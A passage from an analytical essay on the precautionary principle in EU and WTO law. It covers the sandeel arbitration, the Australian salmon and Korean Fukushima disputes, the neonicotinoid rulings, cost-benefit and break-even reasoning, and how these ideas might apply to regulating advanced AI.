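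The EU also argued that the science supported only a smaller closure, around the feeding grounds of kittiwakes raising chicks, because other predators depended less on sandeels or could feed elsewhere. The arbitrators replied that the governments had broader aims, including more resilient sandeel stocks and benefits for other seabirds and marine mammals. Scotland had relied on its own scientific review rather than the model, and its closure also passed.

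Because both closures had an adequate scientific basis, the arbitrators did not have to decide whether the precautionary approach could make up for inadequate advice. The United Kingdom conceded that a government could not invoke precaution in good faith if it had chosen not to seek readily available information.

#### Why England lost and Scotland won

The two closures differed in what the governments had considered before deciding. The agreement gave EU boats full access to UK waters until 30 June 2026, during an "adjustment period" meant to keep fishing arrangements stable after Brexit. Either side could still adopt conservation measures that met the agreement's conditions, so access was not absolute. But the arbitrators held that losing a treaty right is a harm in itself, separate from fishing companies' financial losses.

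| | English waters | Scottish waters |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated loss of revenue for EU boats | £41.2 million a year | £3.1 to £4.0 million a year |
| EU access rights until June 2026 | A brief assertion that the closure broke no access obligations | Identified and weighed against other factors |
| Reason for acting before then | No analysis of urgency | Seabird deaths from avian flu in 2022 |
| Alternatives to a full closure | Smaller closures considered at the consultation stage but not in the final decision | Smaller, seasonal and voluntary closures considered, with reasons for rejecting them |
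| Result on proportionality | Failed | Passed |

The English closure failed because the British government had left the EU's access rights out of its weighing and had not explained why the closure couldn't wait until the adjustment period ended. Scottish officials had noted the same rights and given avian flu as a reason to act sooner. The English closure cost £41.2 million, ten times as much as the Scottish one (first row), but the arbitrators did not find that this was too high. They said that errors in estimating costs or benefits would not by themselves be enough for a closure to fail.

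The alternatives had less influence on the result. British officials had rejected smaller closures during the consultation because boats might move to the remaining open areas and deplete the sandeels there. The EU proposed a closure limited to the feeding range of certain seabirds, but the arbitrators said this was too vague to assess. Someone who challenges a precaution therefore needs to propose a specific alternative, ideally with boundaries and an estimate of its effects.

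### Does lenient review make the test empty?

Critics can use both cases to argue that the test restrains regulators very little. Courts reject most milder alternatives because of uncertainty, a serious threat to health usually decides whether a measure is balanced, and judges intervene only if the result is manifestly wrong. On this view, a regulator with some evidence of a serious danger can adopt almost any measure, and a finding that the measure is proportionate adds nothing.

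Events after the sandeel ruling seem to support them. In its *Government response*, the UK Government promised a process "in good faith" to comply with the ruling. In May 2025, officials advised ministers on a new decision about English waters (UK Government, 2025). This time they discussed the EU's access rights at length and gave reasons for acting before the adjustment period ended, including avian flu, the continuing decline of seabirds and the effects of climate change. They also estimated that EU boats could lose about £30 million a year in the worst case. But they still recommended a full closure.

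The usual reply is that even lenient review makes regulators record their alternatives and reasons. Failing to do so can have legal consequences. In the sandeel ruling, a government lost because of a gap in its reasoning, even though its aim was accepted and its science was adequate. The fipronil judgment had a similar effect, but on the same day in 2018 EU judges upheld restrictions on three neonicotinoid insecticides.

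A duty to give reasons may also affect measures that never reach a court. Officials who will have to explain why a partial ban isn't enough have an incentive to examine one before they decide. If they find that it would work, they may adopt it and avoid a lawsuit. Court cases can't show how often this happens, since they include only the measures that somebody challenged.

The record is also useful when the science improves. Suppose a regulator writes that it rejected a half dose of the feed additive because even a tiny dose might carry the full risk. If later experiments rule that out, the manufacturer can cite the written reason and ask for a new decision. If the regulator had said only that a ban was "appropriate", the manufacturer would have a much weaker basis for that request.

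This reply answers the criticism that the test is empty, but it doesn't show that the test prevents disproportionate measures. A regulator can list every alternative, estimate the costs honestly and still choose a very expensive ban for a small benefit. The judges then have little to object to except the choice itself, and under a manifest error standard they will overturn that choice only in an extreme case.

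## When must a precaution match what was done in similar cases?

An objector may challenge a ban more effectively by comparing it with how the same government treats similar dangers than by arguing that it is disproportionate. If the government bans one product but freely admits another that is at least as dangerous, the objector can ask the government to explain the difference without having to say which policy is right. Two of the conditions in the Communication, consistency with earlier measures and non-discrimination, depend on this kind of comparison.

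### Choosing what to compare

The European Commission wrote the first of these conditions, consistency with earlier measures, for cases where missing data prevent scientists from characterising a risk. Regulators then base the new measure on those already taken in an equivalent area where the data are complete. Suppose toxicologists have barely studied a new wood preservative but know a great deal about an older one with a similar chemical structure, which the government allows outdoors but not indoors. Consistency suggests applying the same rule to the new preservative, rather than banning it completely or only requiring a warning label.

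Non-discrimination requires a government to give equivalent protection in comparable situations, which doesn't always mean identical rules. If one factory's preservative often contains a toxic impurity, the government can require extra tests there because that factory's situation is different. The Commission warned against using geographical origin or the production process as an arbitrary reason for different treatment. Origin can be a good reason when it affects the risk, since fruit from a region with a plant pest may carry the pest.

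Both conditions require a comparator, which is another case to judge the measure against. A dispute between Japan and South Korea shows how much the choice of comparator can matter. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, South Korea banned fish from eight Japanese prefectures and required extra radioactivity tests on Japanese food. Japan complained under Article 2.3 of the SPS Agreement, which forbids arbitrary discrimination between countries where "identical or similar conditions prevail".

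The panel that first heard the case compared Japanese food with food from other countries. In 2013, generally less than 1 per cent of Japanese samples exceeded South Korea's limit for radioactive caesium, and most food from other countries was also below the limit. The panel concluded that conditions were similar and that South Korea was discriminating by keeping its measures in force.

The WTO panel ruled against South Korea after comparing only the contamination in fish. In 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body held that the panel should also have fully considered conditions in Japan that might contaminate food later. Groundwater was still flowing into the damaged plant, and one expert thought caesium concentrations were probably higher in Japanese food than elsewhere, though far below the limit. SeafoodSource's *WTO Appellate Body upholds Korean restrictions on Japanese food imports* reports that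 the Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding. The Appellate Body did not decide whether conditions in Japan differed from those elsewhere.

The wider comparison suits precautions because they are meant to prevent harm that hasn't yet appeared. It also makes discrimination harder to prove, because even an exporter that tests its fish can't show that nothing will leak next year.

### Salmon, bait herring and aquarium fish

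The leading case on consistency is Canada's complaint about Australian salmon rules. From 1975 Australia barred uncooked salmon to keep out fish diseases, but it admitted other fish that could carry some of the same diseases, including live ornamental fish and whole frozen herring for bait.

Article 5.5 of the SPS Agreement restricts differences of this kind. A complaining country has to establish three elements:

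- the other country has chosen different levels of protection in comparable situations;
- the difference is arbitrary or unjustifiable;
- the difference results in discrimination or a disguised restriction on international trade.

In *Australia* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body made comparability easy to establish. It held that two situations were comparable if either the diseases or their biological and economic consequences were similar, rejecting Australia's argument that both had to be. It also held that the products needed to share only one disease of concern. It could therefore compare salmon for human consumption with aquarium fish.

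Canada had to show more than a shared disease to prove that the difference was arbitrary. Australia described its level of protection for salmon as "very conservative", yet the evidence suggested that bait herring and ornamental fish were at least as risky. This is plausible, since anglers put bait straight into the water, while most imported salmon goes to kitchens. The panel also compared salmon with cod, haddock, eel and other fish for eating, but based its finding of arbitrariness only on the bait and ornamental fish. A challenger's best comparator is therefore something that the government treats more leniently even though it is at least as dangerous.

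The last element concerns whether health was the real reason for the difference. The panel had relied on six facts, which the Appellate Body reviewed one by one:

| Fact | Appellate Body's view |
|---|---|
| The difference in protection was arbitrary | A warning signal |
| The difference was large: a ban on salmon, but admission for the other fish | A separate warning signal |
| Australia had no proper risk assessment | A strong indication that the measure wasn't really about health |
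| Australia discriminated between salmon and the other fish | Excluded, because it repeated the first fact |
| A 1995 draft report recommended admitting salmon under conditions, but the 1996 final report recommended keeping the ban and didn't explain the change | Relevant, but not sufficient proof |
| Australia might not control the movement of its own salmon as strictly | Relevant, but of little weight |

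The panel suspected that pressure from Australia's salmon industry might explain the change between the two reports. The Appellate Body agreed that the five remaining facts together showed a disguised restriction on trade.

It couldn't decide whether a less restrictive measure would have met Australia's chosen level of protection, because nobody had properly evaluated how well the alternatives worked. The comparison with bait required only a judgement about which of two risks was greater. The consistency requirement can therefore restrain a government when the evidence is too poor to apply the necessity test.

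The consistency requirement also limits a government's freedom to set its level of protection to justify the measure it wants, which Majone called the "adjustable peg". Australia could choose an extreme level of protection against fish diseases, but it would then have had to apply something similar to bait and aquarium fish. Anglers and aquarium owners would probably have objected, whereas the salmon ban mainly hurt foreigners and shoppers.

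Taylor (2000) reports in *The WTO Panel Decision on Australia's Salmon Import Guidelines* that Australia lifted the ban in July 1999 and announced new rules for salmon, other marine fish and ornamental fish. Canada challenged the new salmon rules too, but a panel upheld all but one provision and found the rules consistent with those for comparable fish. Australia could therefore keep strict import rules as long as it applied them more evenly.

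### What an unexplained difference proves

Unequal strictness counts as evidence of protectionism. A government that feared a fish disease would worry about every product that might carry it, so restrictions aimed mainly at salmon suggest that the purpose is to protect domestic salmon farmers.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often honest governments leave similar gaps. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 per cent of governments with a genuine health concern would leave a gap as wide as Australia's, compared with 60 per cent of protectionist governments. If the two motives seemed equally likely beforehand, the gap raises the probability of protectionism to

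0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86 per cent.

Counting the same gap twice under different names would give 97 per cent, so the Appellate Body was right to exclude the fact that repeated another. The calculation also shows why governments should have a chance to explain the gap, since a good explanation makes it much less surprising in an honest government.

The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in the *German Beer* case of 1987, which Majone also discusses. Germany defended a ban on additives in beer by citing the general risks of consuming additives. But it allowed some of the same additives in almost all other drinks, and the Court rejected the ban.

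The dispute over hormone-treated beef had a different outcome. Majone reports that the panel found the EU's policy inconsistent and therefore in breach of Article 5.5. The EU had banned growth hormones for cattle but let pig farmers use carbadox and olaquindox, which also promote growth. The Appellate Body agreed that this difference was unjustified, but not that it amounted to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The European Commission welcomed the ruling, noting that the Appellate Body had reversed two of the panel's three conclusions, though it upheld the requirement for a risk assessment.

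European consumers were afraid of hormones, and a government responding to that fear might leave the same gap as a protectionist one. Allowing for this would make the 10 per cent figure much higher, and the gap would then be much weaker evidence of protectionism. The policy would still be inconsistent, but inconsistency caused by public fear is a different fault from protectionism.

### When the earlier measure was wrong

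A requirement to match earlier measures can preserve old mistakes. The Commission tried to choose good comparators by specifying areas where all the scientific data are available, but governments can be lenient even when the data are excellent, as they are for tobacco. Suppose a company invents an inhaled stimulant, and early evidence suggests that it is about as harmful as smoking. Consistency with tobacco policy would mean allowing its sale to adults with a warning and a tax, though most people would probably rather keep it off the market.

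A finding of inconsistency doesn't determine which of the two policies has to change, so the government could resolve it by banning tobacco too. But it may be unable to do this for many years, and requiring it to allow a second dangerous product in the meantime would be perverse.

A better reply is that there are objective grounds for treating the two products differently. Millions of people are already addicted to tobacco, and nobody is addicted to the new stimulant, so a ban on the stimulant would be easier to enforce and would take less away from people. But if regulators apply this argument to everything new, the stricter rules will protect older and possibly worse products. For example, a power company might keep burning coal because the rules for a cleaner technology are much stricter. The regulator should therefore explain why the difference is justified for the particular product,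 and should consider tightening the rules for the older product as well.

Majone warns that precautions adopted case by case, often under political pressure, can distort priorities and make regulation inconsistent. This risk is a good reason to require an explanation for each departure from earlier practice, but it doesn't justify copying a policy known to be too weak.

Consistency is also hard to apply when a hazard seems to have no equivalent. Carbon nanotubes, which are microscopic cylinders of carbon, have the same chemical composition as the graphite in pencils, but some are long, thin fibres like those of asbestos. Comparing them to graphite would support almost no restrictions, while comparing them to asbestos would support a ban. The better comparison depends on how the harm would occur. Asbestos damages the lungs partly because of the shape and durability of its fibres, so it is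 the more useful comparison for workers who might inhale nanotubes. Graphite may be an adequate comparison for nanotubes sealed inside a tennis racket.

The Appellate Body did something similar in the salmon case. It looked for a product that could spread the same diseases as salmon, whether or not the two were alike in other ways. A new technology will usually share some danger with an older one, even if nothing resembles it as a whole.

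### Which industries should AI be compared with?

People who want stricter rules for advanced AI often compare it with medicines, civil aviation or nuclear power. The table's figures for aviation and British nuclear plants come from Ziosi and colleagues.

| | What regulators approve before use | Risk they tolerate | What this would imply for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | A product for stated uses, after trials in stages | Depends on the expected benefit to patients | Approval for particular uses, starting with small groups, and no single risk limit |
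| Civil aviation | An aircraft design, and later major changes to it | At most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours | Approval of each model and major update, with a numerical limit |
| Nuclear plants | Construction, and later operation, at a particular site | Unacceptable above a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Approval before training as well as before release, and further reductions in risk where reasonably practicable |

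Regulators in all three industries require approval before use, so anyone who compares AI only with these industries will conclude that AI needs approval too. A developer could reply that the right comparator is office software or a search engine, which companies release without approval. Arguing about what AI resembles as a whole can't settle this, so it makes more sense to compare particular dangers. An AI model that drafts letters has much the same risks as other office software, whereas one that could help design a dangerous virus shares a danger with laboratories that handle such viruses. A single model may do both, so it may need more than one comparator.

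Medicines are a good comparison for AI systems that advise patients. The Commission cited drugs as an example of products that the law treats as dangerous until the company shows otherwise. Regulators accept worse side effects from a cancer drug than from a headache pill because the patient has more to gain. This reasoning is less useful for a model that might help a terrorist, since the victims aren't the people who benefit from using it. Approving each use separately would also be impractical for a model that people use for thousands of tasks.

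Nuclear power is a closer comparison in this respect, because a serious accident harms people who never agreed to the risk. Requiring approval before a plant is built is also roughly like requiring approval before an AI model is trained, which would matter if the model could be stolen or cause harm before its release. But if strict nuclear rules have kept coal plants open, as some critics think, equally strict rules for AI would repeat the mistake of being too strict.

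Aviation offers the most precise figure, but nobody knows how to translate it. Suppose a regulator counted each hour that one copy of a model runs as a flight-hour. If a company ran 100,000 copies all year, they would accumulate

100,000 × 8,760 = 876 million hours.

At one catastrophic failure per billion hours, the regulator would tolerate almost 0.9 catastrophes a year on average. If it instead treated the whole model as one nuclear plant, even the upper British limit would allow a yearly risk of only 1 in 10,000, nearly 9,000 times lower. An aircraft crash rarely kills more than a few hundred people, while some of the AI accidents that worry experts could kill far more. Before a regulator borrows a figure from another industry, it therefore has to decide whether to apply the figure to each copy, model or company, and what size of disaster it should cover.

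## Does a duty to weigh costs and benefits undercut precaution?

Comparing a new hazard with an older one doesn't require a regulator to estimate what a precaution will achieve, but weighing costs and benefits seems to. This already worried some supporters of precaution before the Commission published its Communication. On 25 January 2000, eight days before publication, the European Environmental Bureau urged the Commission not to hold back the principle out of financial concerns, according to Agence Europe's *In a memorandum, the EEB sets out its concept of "precautionary principle"* (2000).

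The worry can be put as a short argument:

1. Governments need precaution when nobody can give reliable probabilities for a harm.
2. Cost-benefit analysis needs those probabilities, because it weights the value of each outcome by its probability.
3. So if a government may act only after a cost-benefit analysis has favoured a measure, it can't act in the cases for which it needs precaution.

Suppose chemists find a flame retardant in breast milk, and animal studies suggest it might impair brain development. Accountants can work out within a month that a ban would cost furniture makers 80 million euros a year. Toxicologists may need ten years to find out whether the chemical harms thousands of children or none. If the health ministry has to show that the benefits of a ban exceed 80 million euros a year, it may have to wait those ten years, although nobody has shown that the chemical is safe.

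Steel rejects exclusive reliance on cost-benefit analysis for the same reason, but his meta-precautionary principle allows regulators to count costs and benefits where they can. The argument therefore depends on the words "only after" in the third step. A duty to examine the likely effects need not bring back the paralysis that a duty to prove a net benefit would.

### What the Communication asks for

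The duty to weigh costs and benefits comes from the treaty. The article that named the precautionary principle also required EU environmental policy to take account of "the potential benefits and costs of action or lack of action". The European Commission said in the Communication that this examination must be wider than economics, and can cover how well the options would work and whether the public would accept them. It should include an economic cost-benefit analysis only where this is "appropriate and possible". The Commission added that a society may be willing to pay more to protect something it prioritizes, such as health or the environment.

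In its guidance on when to act, the Commission also wrote that the absence of a quantitative estimate of the probability of harm "should not be used to justify inaction". The health ministry could therefore record the 80 million euros, describe what the animal studies suggest, and ban the flame retardant without quantifying the benefit.

In its guidelines, the Commission told authorities to compare the "most likely" consequences of acting and of not acting, a phrase that is less helpful to precaution. Suppose a chemical store has a 1 in 100 chance of exploding and destroying a town. The most likely consequence of leaving it alone is that nothing happens, and the most likely consequence of moving it is a large bill. Taken literally, the comparison would favour inaction against every improbable disaster. The Commission can't have meant this, since it also told authorities to consider potential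 long-term effects, but "plausible consequences" would have been a better phrase.

The priority for health is also unclear. In its summary the Commission wrote that protecting health "takes precedence" over economic considerations, but in the main text only that health deserves greater weight. If health only has greater weight, large costs could still outweigh the health benefits. For example, if the ministry counted every euro of health benefit double, an 80-million-euro ban would need 40 million euros of benefits. Strict precedence would mean that no cost could count against a health measure, which is hard to reconcile with proportionality. Neither reading resolves the case where banning the flame retardant would lead to more deaths in house fires, because the ban would then both protect and harm health.

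### The annex that saved a restriction

The Commission restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides in May 2013 and another insecticide, fipronil, that August because of the risk to bees. The manufacturers sued, and the General Court of the European Union decided both sets of cases on 17 May 2018.

In *BASF Agro v Commission*, the judges annulled limits on fipronil that had applied for almost five years, because the Commission had not compared acting with not acting before imposing them. The limits confined products containing fipronil to greenhouses and to the seeds of a few vegetables harvested before they flower, such as leeks and onions. The judges left in place a ban on selling and sowing treated seeds, but only because BASF didn't sell such seeds and so had no right to challenge it.

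Bayer and Syngenta made the same complaint about the neonicotinoid restrictions, which covered around 100 crops, including maize, oilseed rape and sunflowers. Syngenta also asked for at least 367.9 million euros in compensation. They lost. In the General Court of the European Union's *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), the judges found that the Commission had made the comparison, and they relied mainly on an internal note of 21 January 2013 to the commissioner responsible. An annex to the note:

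- gave the main results of a study, supplied by the companies, of what a ban would do to the economy, jobs and the environment;
- admitted that the Commission had no complete overview of the alternative pesticides;
- mentioned that environmental groups, and a study for the European Parliament, favoured a total ban.

The judges held that an authority must actually examine the positive and negative effects of acting and of not acting, and take them into account in its decision. It doesn't have to write a formal report or calculate the effects precisely. They reasoned that precise calculations will usually be impossible because the results depend on variables that are "by definition, unknown". The ruling therefore contradicts the third step of the argument, since the law requires authorities to examine the effects but not to prove them.

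The judges also held that the Commission didn't have to delay the restrictions until the gaps in the evidence were filled, which Bayer and the Commission agreed would take at least one or two years. They held that the Commission's own staff could assess a 1,000-page study that Bayer had submitted late in the process.

The Pfizer court treated cost-benefit analysis as one expression of proportionality, which helps to explain why judges enforce the duty to weigh costs and benefits. An authority that hasn't considered what a measure will cost, or what it might prevent, has no basis for saying that the burden isn't excessive. But it can often make that judgement without putting a monetary value on every cost and benefit.

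### How much does the duty demand?

Bayer appealed, arguing that the Commission had relied on a four-bullet summary of an industry study and that accepting this made the duty meaningless. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the appeal in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021). It stressed that the Commission had compared the consequences, not merely informed itself about them. The Commission also knew that member states could grant temporary exemptions and that farmers in some states had managed without these products.

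The Court of Justice did not decide whether the pesticide regulation contains an independent duty to examine costs and benefits. The regulation requires only a risk assessment, and if a substance no longer meets the approval criteria, the Commission must amend or withdraw its approval. The fipronil judgment remains the clearest authority for the duty, but its scope is less certain than it seemed in 2018.

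The evidence about farmers was also thin. Germany, France, Italy and Slovenia had suspended some uses of the insecticides for several years and hadn't reported harm to productivity or the environment. Syngenta objected that "if one does not look one will not find", but the General Court allowed the Commission to infer from the lack of reports that any harm was insignificant. That inference is reasonable for harvests, because farmers who lost crops would probably have complained, but it is weaker for the environment, since farmers may have switched to other pesticides whose effects nobody was monitoring.

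Bozzini and Stokes (2018), in *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids*, note that the Commission has since set itself a stricter standard. Its 2017 handbook for officials requires a proportionate impact assessment for "every decision invoking the precautionary principle". If "proportionate" allows a short assessment when a danger is urgent, this seems better than the court's minimum, because an official who has to write down the alternatives is more likely to notice that nobody knows what farmers will spray instead.

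Environmental campaigners now rely on the duty themselves. foodwatch's *Legal Opinion Food and Feed Safety Omnibus* (2026) attacks a Commission proposal to loosen the EU's pesticide rules, partly because the Commission carried out no impact assessment. The Commission had answered that the changes were technical, had no viable alternatives and wouldn't alter the policy's core objectives. In its supporting document, it analysed the savings for companies and authorities in detail, but merely asserted that protection of health and the environment would continue or improve.

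The opinion's main argument is that EU lawmakers must be able to show that they considered all the relevant factors, which they can't do without information about the harm. This is advocacy by a campaign group, and it takes a requirement that judges formulated for economic losses and applies it to health and the environment. The extension is reasonable, because if a government must examine what restricting a pesticide costs industry, it should also examine how ending the restriction may harm everyone else.

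### Does Steel reject a caricature?

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can reply that, contrary to what Steel's objection assumes, competent analysts do not require proof of a net benefit. The method gives no special status to inaction. An analyst who lacks statistics can use expert judgement, try a range of probabilities, and include the value of waiting for better information. If toxicologists think there is a 10 per cent chance that the flame retardant does 2 billion euros' worth of harm a year, the expected annual harm is 200 million euros, and the analysis favours the 80-million-euro ban even without proof of harm.

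This is a good defence of the method, but governments don't always use it so evenly. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions President Reagan's order of February 1981, which required a cost-benefit analysis of new federal regulations before approval. Under such a rule, officials have to justify regulating a danger but not leaving it alone. Steel's objection applies to that rule even if it doesn't apply to the textbook method.

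Sunstein defends cost-benefit analysis as a remedy for the selective attention he finds in precautionary thinking, because listing all the major effects makes it harder to overlook any of them. In the flame retardant case, a ministry that looked only at the studies of brain development might forget about the fires. But a list doesn't require probabilities, so this argument supports the Commission's broad examination as much as it supports a calculation in euros.

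In his review of Steel's book, Manson worries about the opposite bias. Steel wants precaution to influence how scientists assess evidence, which kinds of decision rule governments adopt, and which version of the principle regulators apply. Manson thinks this could count the same harm two or three times. Suppose scientists choose methods that double the estimated risk of a genetically modified crop, the government tells regulators to count health harms double, and the regulators then act at half the usual level of risk. The crop then faces a standard eight times as strict as usual, although nobody decided that it should. Steel could avoid this by having someone calculate the combined safety margin, which is easier if scientists report their best estimate separately from any margin.

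Sunstein also makes an exception to cost-benefit analysis for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign probabilities, according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025). For these he proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which regulators adopt a large margin of safety and choose the least costly means of achieving it. This is close to Steel's view, which also includes an efficiency requirement. Sunstein and Steel disagree more about ordinary dangers such as arsenic in drinking water, for which analysts can produce numbers that may not be reliable.

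### How likely would the disaster have to be?

Analysts can often do without an exact probability by turning the calculation around. Let *c* be the cost of a measure, *L* the size of the possible loss, *p* the probability of the loss without the measure, and *f* the fraction by which the measure reduces that probability. The expected benefit is *pfL*, so the measure is worth its cost if

*p* > *c* / (*fL*).

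In break-even analysis, the analyst works out the right-hand side and then judges only whether *p* is higher. Suppose a measure costs 1 per cent of a year's output and halves the chance of a loss worth 50 years' output. It pays if the chance exceeds

0.01 / (0.5 × 50) = 0.0004, or 0.04 per cent.

If some experts put the probability at 0.1 per cent and others at 10 per cent, they don't have to resolve their disagreement, because the measure is worth its cost on either estimate. If the estimates ran from 0.001 to 1 per cent, the calculation wouldn't settle whether the measure was worth its cost, but the experts would know which part of their disagreement mattered.

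The result is only as good as the other figures:

| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.04 per cent |
| The cost recurs every year for ten years | 0.4 per cent |
| The measure reduces the chance by a twentieth instead of a half | 0.4 per cent |
| The loss is worth 5 years' output instead of 50 | 0.4 per cent |
| All three changes | 40 per cent |

A supporter and an opponent could each choose defensible figures and reach thresholds a thousand times apart. The fraction *f* is usually the hardest to estimate, because people who don't know how a disaster would happen can't easily say how much a measure would help. It may be easier to estimate the absolute reduction in probability, *pf*. In the original example, this reduction must exceed 0.01/50, or 1 in 5,000.

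The calculation should also include any dangers the measure itself creates. A 1 in 10,000 chance of an equally large loss would add 0.005 to the cost and raise the threshold from 0.04 to 0.06 per cent.

Very large losses cause a different problem. If someone values a disaster at a million years' output, the probability threshold falls to 1 in 50 million, and nobody can judge whether a new danger is more or less likely than that. Almost any frightening story would then justify spending 1 per cent of output. Regulators need a separate test for which dangers to include in the calculation, such as Steel's knowledge condition or the EU courts' refusal to accept purely hypothetical risks.

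### Is it worth paying to reduce the risk from AI?

The dispute over cost-benefit analysis has reappeared in AI policy. Druzin and his co-authors quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks (risks to humanity's survival). He argues that regulators should wait until they know more, because AI's benefits are certain and substantial, while experts disagree about whether the danger exists.

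McGinnis is right that forgone benefits are a cost. If delays to useful products raised a rule's cost from 1 to 3 per cent of a year's output, the break-even probability in the original example would rise from 0.04 to 0.12 per cent. But disagreement among experts doesn't make the probability zero, and the probability could easily be above 0.12 per cent. Waiting for more knowledge is also of no use unless the knowledge arrives before the harm.

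Druzin and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that international law already obliges states to regulate AI's existential risk. They argue that the precautionary principle has spread from environmental law to health and safety and is now a general principle of international law. In their view, AI meets the principle's conditions because many AI experts fear serious and irreversible harm. They argue that the right to life then requires states to protect people from this threat, including when private companies create it.

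The legal basis for a duty of precaution is contested. As the article acknowledges, a WTO panel found in 2006 that the precautionary principle's status in general international law was still being debated. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that states must apply the precautionary approach, but it was discussing marine pollution from greenhouse gases. Even if the duty exists, states would still have to choose a measure, and costs would matter to that choice.

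The article also proposes that governments keep AI products off the market until their potential adverse effects are "fully understood". Nobody fully understands the effects of a general-purpose technology in advance, so this would shift an impossible burden of proof from regulators to developers.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) compared AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He also used the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Jones concluded that spending at least 1 per cent of output a year on reducing AI risk can be justified, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

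A rough version of the calculation shows what this depends on. If a statistical life is worth 10 million dollars, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, which is more than a year's output per person in the United States. Spending 1 per cent of output costs each person about 860 dollars a year, or 17,200 dollars over 20 years, ignoring growth and interest. To be worth this, the spending must reduce the risk of death by

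17,200 / 10,000,000 ≈ 0.17 percentage points.

If the risk is 5 per cent, the spending has to remove only about a thirtieth of it to be worthwhile, and if the risk is 1 per cent, about a sixth. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the spending isn't worth it even if it removes the whole risk.

The case for spending is strong for anyone who thinks the risk is a few per cent and that safety work can reduce it. The second belief needs as much evidence as the first, because spending on ineffective research would not reduce the risk. The value of a statistical life is also a doubtful guide to how much to spend on preventing extinction, because it is based on people's choices about small risks to themselves, in a world that would continue if they died.

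This kind of calculation supports some precautions better than others. AI safety research costs money but needn't delay useful AI products, so its cost is fairly clear. A rule that slowed AI development could also delay medicines, discoveries and income, and nobody can estimate the harm from that delay with much more confidence than the risk itself.

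## How long may a provisional measure last?

The last of the Commission's five principles makes precautionary measures provisional, because a government that weighs costs and benefits today may get a different answer in five years, when scientists know more.

Since the European Commission let a measure last only while the evidence is inconclusive *and* the risk seems too high to impose on society, it can end in three ways:

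- Research shows that the danger is small enough to accept, and the authority lifts the measure.
- Research confirms the danger, and an ordinary permanent rule replaces the precautionary one.
- The data stay poor, but the authority decides that society can live with the risk after all.

The Commission generally linked the end of a measure to the state of knowledge rather than a date, though it accepted that new findings might require a change by a particular deadline. It also wanted research to continue while the measure lasted. For measures that fall under trade law, it said that tight budgets and political priorities should not excuse long delays in getting results or acting on them.

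The condition about evidence, read literally, might always be met, because scientific data are never fully conclusive. The Communication contains no answer to Prodi's question of how complete knowledge must be before a government lifts a restriction, so the authority that imposed the measure also decides when the evidence is good enough to end it.

### Who has to produce the evidence?

If a measure lasts until the evidence is available, it matters a great deal who has to provide that evidence. For drugs, pesticides and food additives, EU law requires the company to provide it, and until the company has done so, the authorities may approve the product only for tests. For most other products, the consumer, association or public authority that suspects a danger has to demonstrate it.

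The Commission didn't explain at length why it let authorities transfer this burden to the producer only case by case. The likely reason is that lawmakers already require prior approval for the kinds of product they consider hazardous. If the reversed burden covered everything on the market, a carpenter would have to prove that a chair was safe before selling it. Since nobody can prove that a product will never do harm, an objector could then block almost anything by raising new doubts.

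There is a good argument for using the reversed burden more often than the Commission seems to have expected. A company that loses sales during a ban has a reason to pay for the missing studies, while a government whose ban suits its own farmers does not. The Commission hoped that companies in this position would pay voluntarily. But a company will prefer studies likely to favour its product, so the regulator should agree the methods with it beforehand. If any competitor can sell the same substance, each company may be unwilling to pay for research that benefits them all.

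### Article 5.7 and the codling moth

Trade law contains a binding version of the review condition. Under the SPS Agreement, a WTO member normally may not maintain a health measure without sufficient scientific evidence. Article 5.7 makes an exception for provisional measures. In *Japan–Agricultural Products II*, decided in February 1999, the WTO's Appellate Body drew four requirements from it:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
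2. The government bases the measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. It seeks the additional information necessary for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure accordingly within a reasonable period of time.

The first two requirements apply when a government adopts the measure, and the other two are conditions for keeping it. The requirements are cumulative, so a government that fails to meet any one loses the protection of Article 5.7.

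The dispute was about the codling moth, a fruit pest that had not reached Japan. Japan kept out apples, cherries, walnuts and several other products from countries with the moth, unless the exporter could kill the insects by fumigation and cold storage. According to the summary of the WTO's *Japan*, the United States complained that Japan demanded new tests for every variety, even when the treatment had worked on other varieties of the same fruit.

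Japan argued that, if its evidence was insufficient, the testing rule still qualified as a provisional measure. It lost on the third and fourth requirements. The information Japan had collected did not address the central question of whether differences between varieties change how well the treatment works. The Appellate Body accepted that Article 5.7 requires a government only to *seek* information, not to obtain any particular result. But the research has to bear on the risk the measure is meant to reduce.

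The judges held that the "reasonable period" depends on the circumstances of each case, including how difficult the information is to obtain and what kind of measure it is. In this case the information was relatively easy to collect. Japan's duty to review had begun only on 1 January 1995, when the SPS Agreement took effect, but they found that about four years was already too long. The EU, a third party in the case, had argued that four years was not unreasonable and that the period should depend on the risk involved.

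This test works well against a government that leaves an easy question unanswered, but it is much weaker when the question is hard, because governments are allowed more time for difficult research. A government that funds relevant studies and keeps getting inconclusive results could comply with Article 5.7 for decades.

### The hormone ban

The EU's ban on hormone-treated beef predates the SPS Agreement. In the 1970s, consumers were alarmed by reports that French veal producers were illegally using a synthetic hormone and that Italian adolescents had hormonal irregularities. The EU prohibited hormones for growth promotion in 1981 and fully applied the ban to imports from 1 January 1989. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*, the ban mattered so much to the United States because about two thirds of its cattle receive such hormones, which make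 them grow faster on less feed. American regulators maintain that the hormone residues in the meat have no physiological significance for people.

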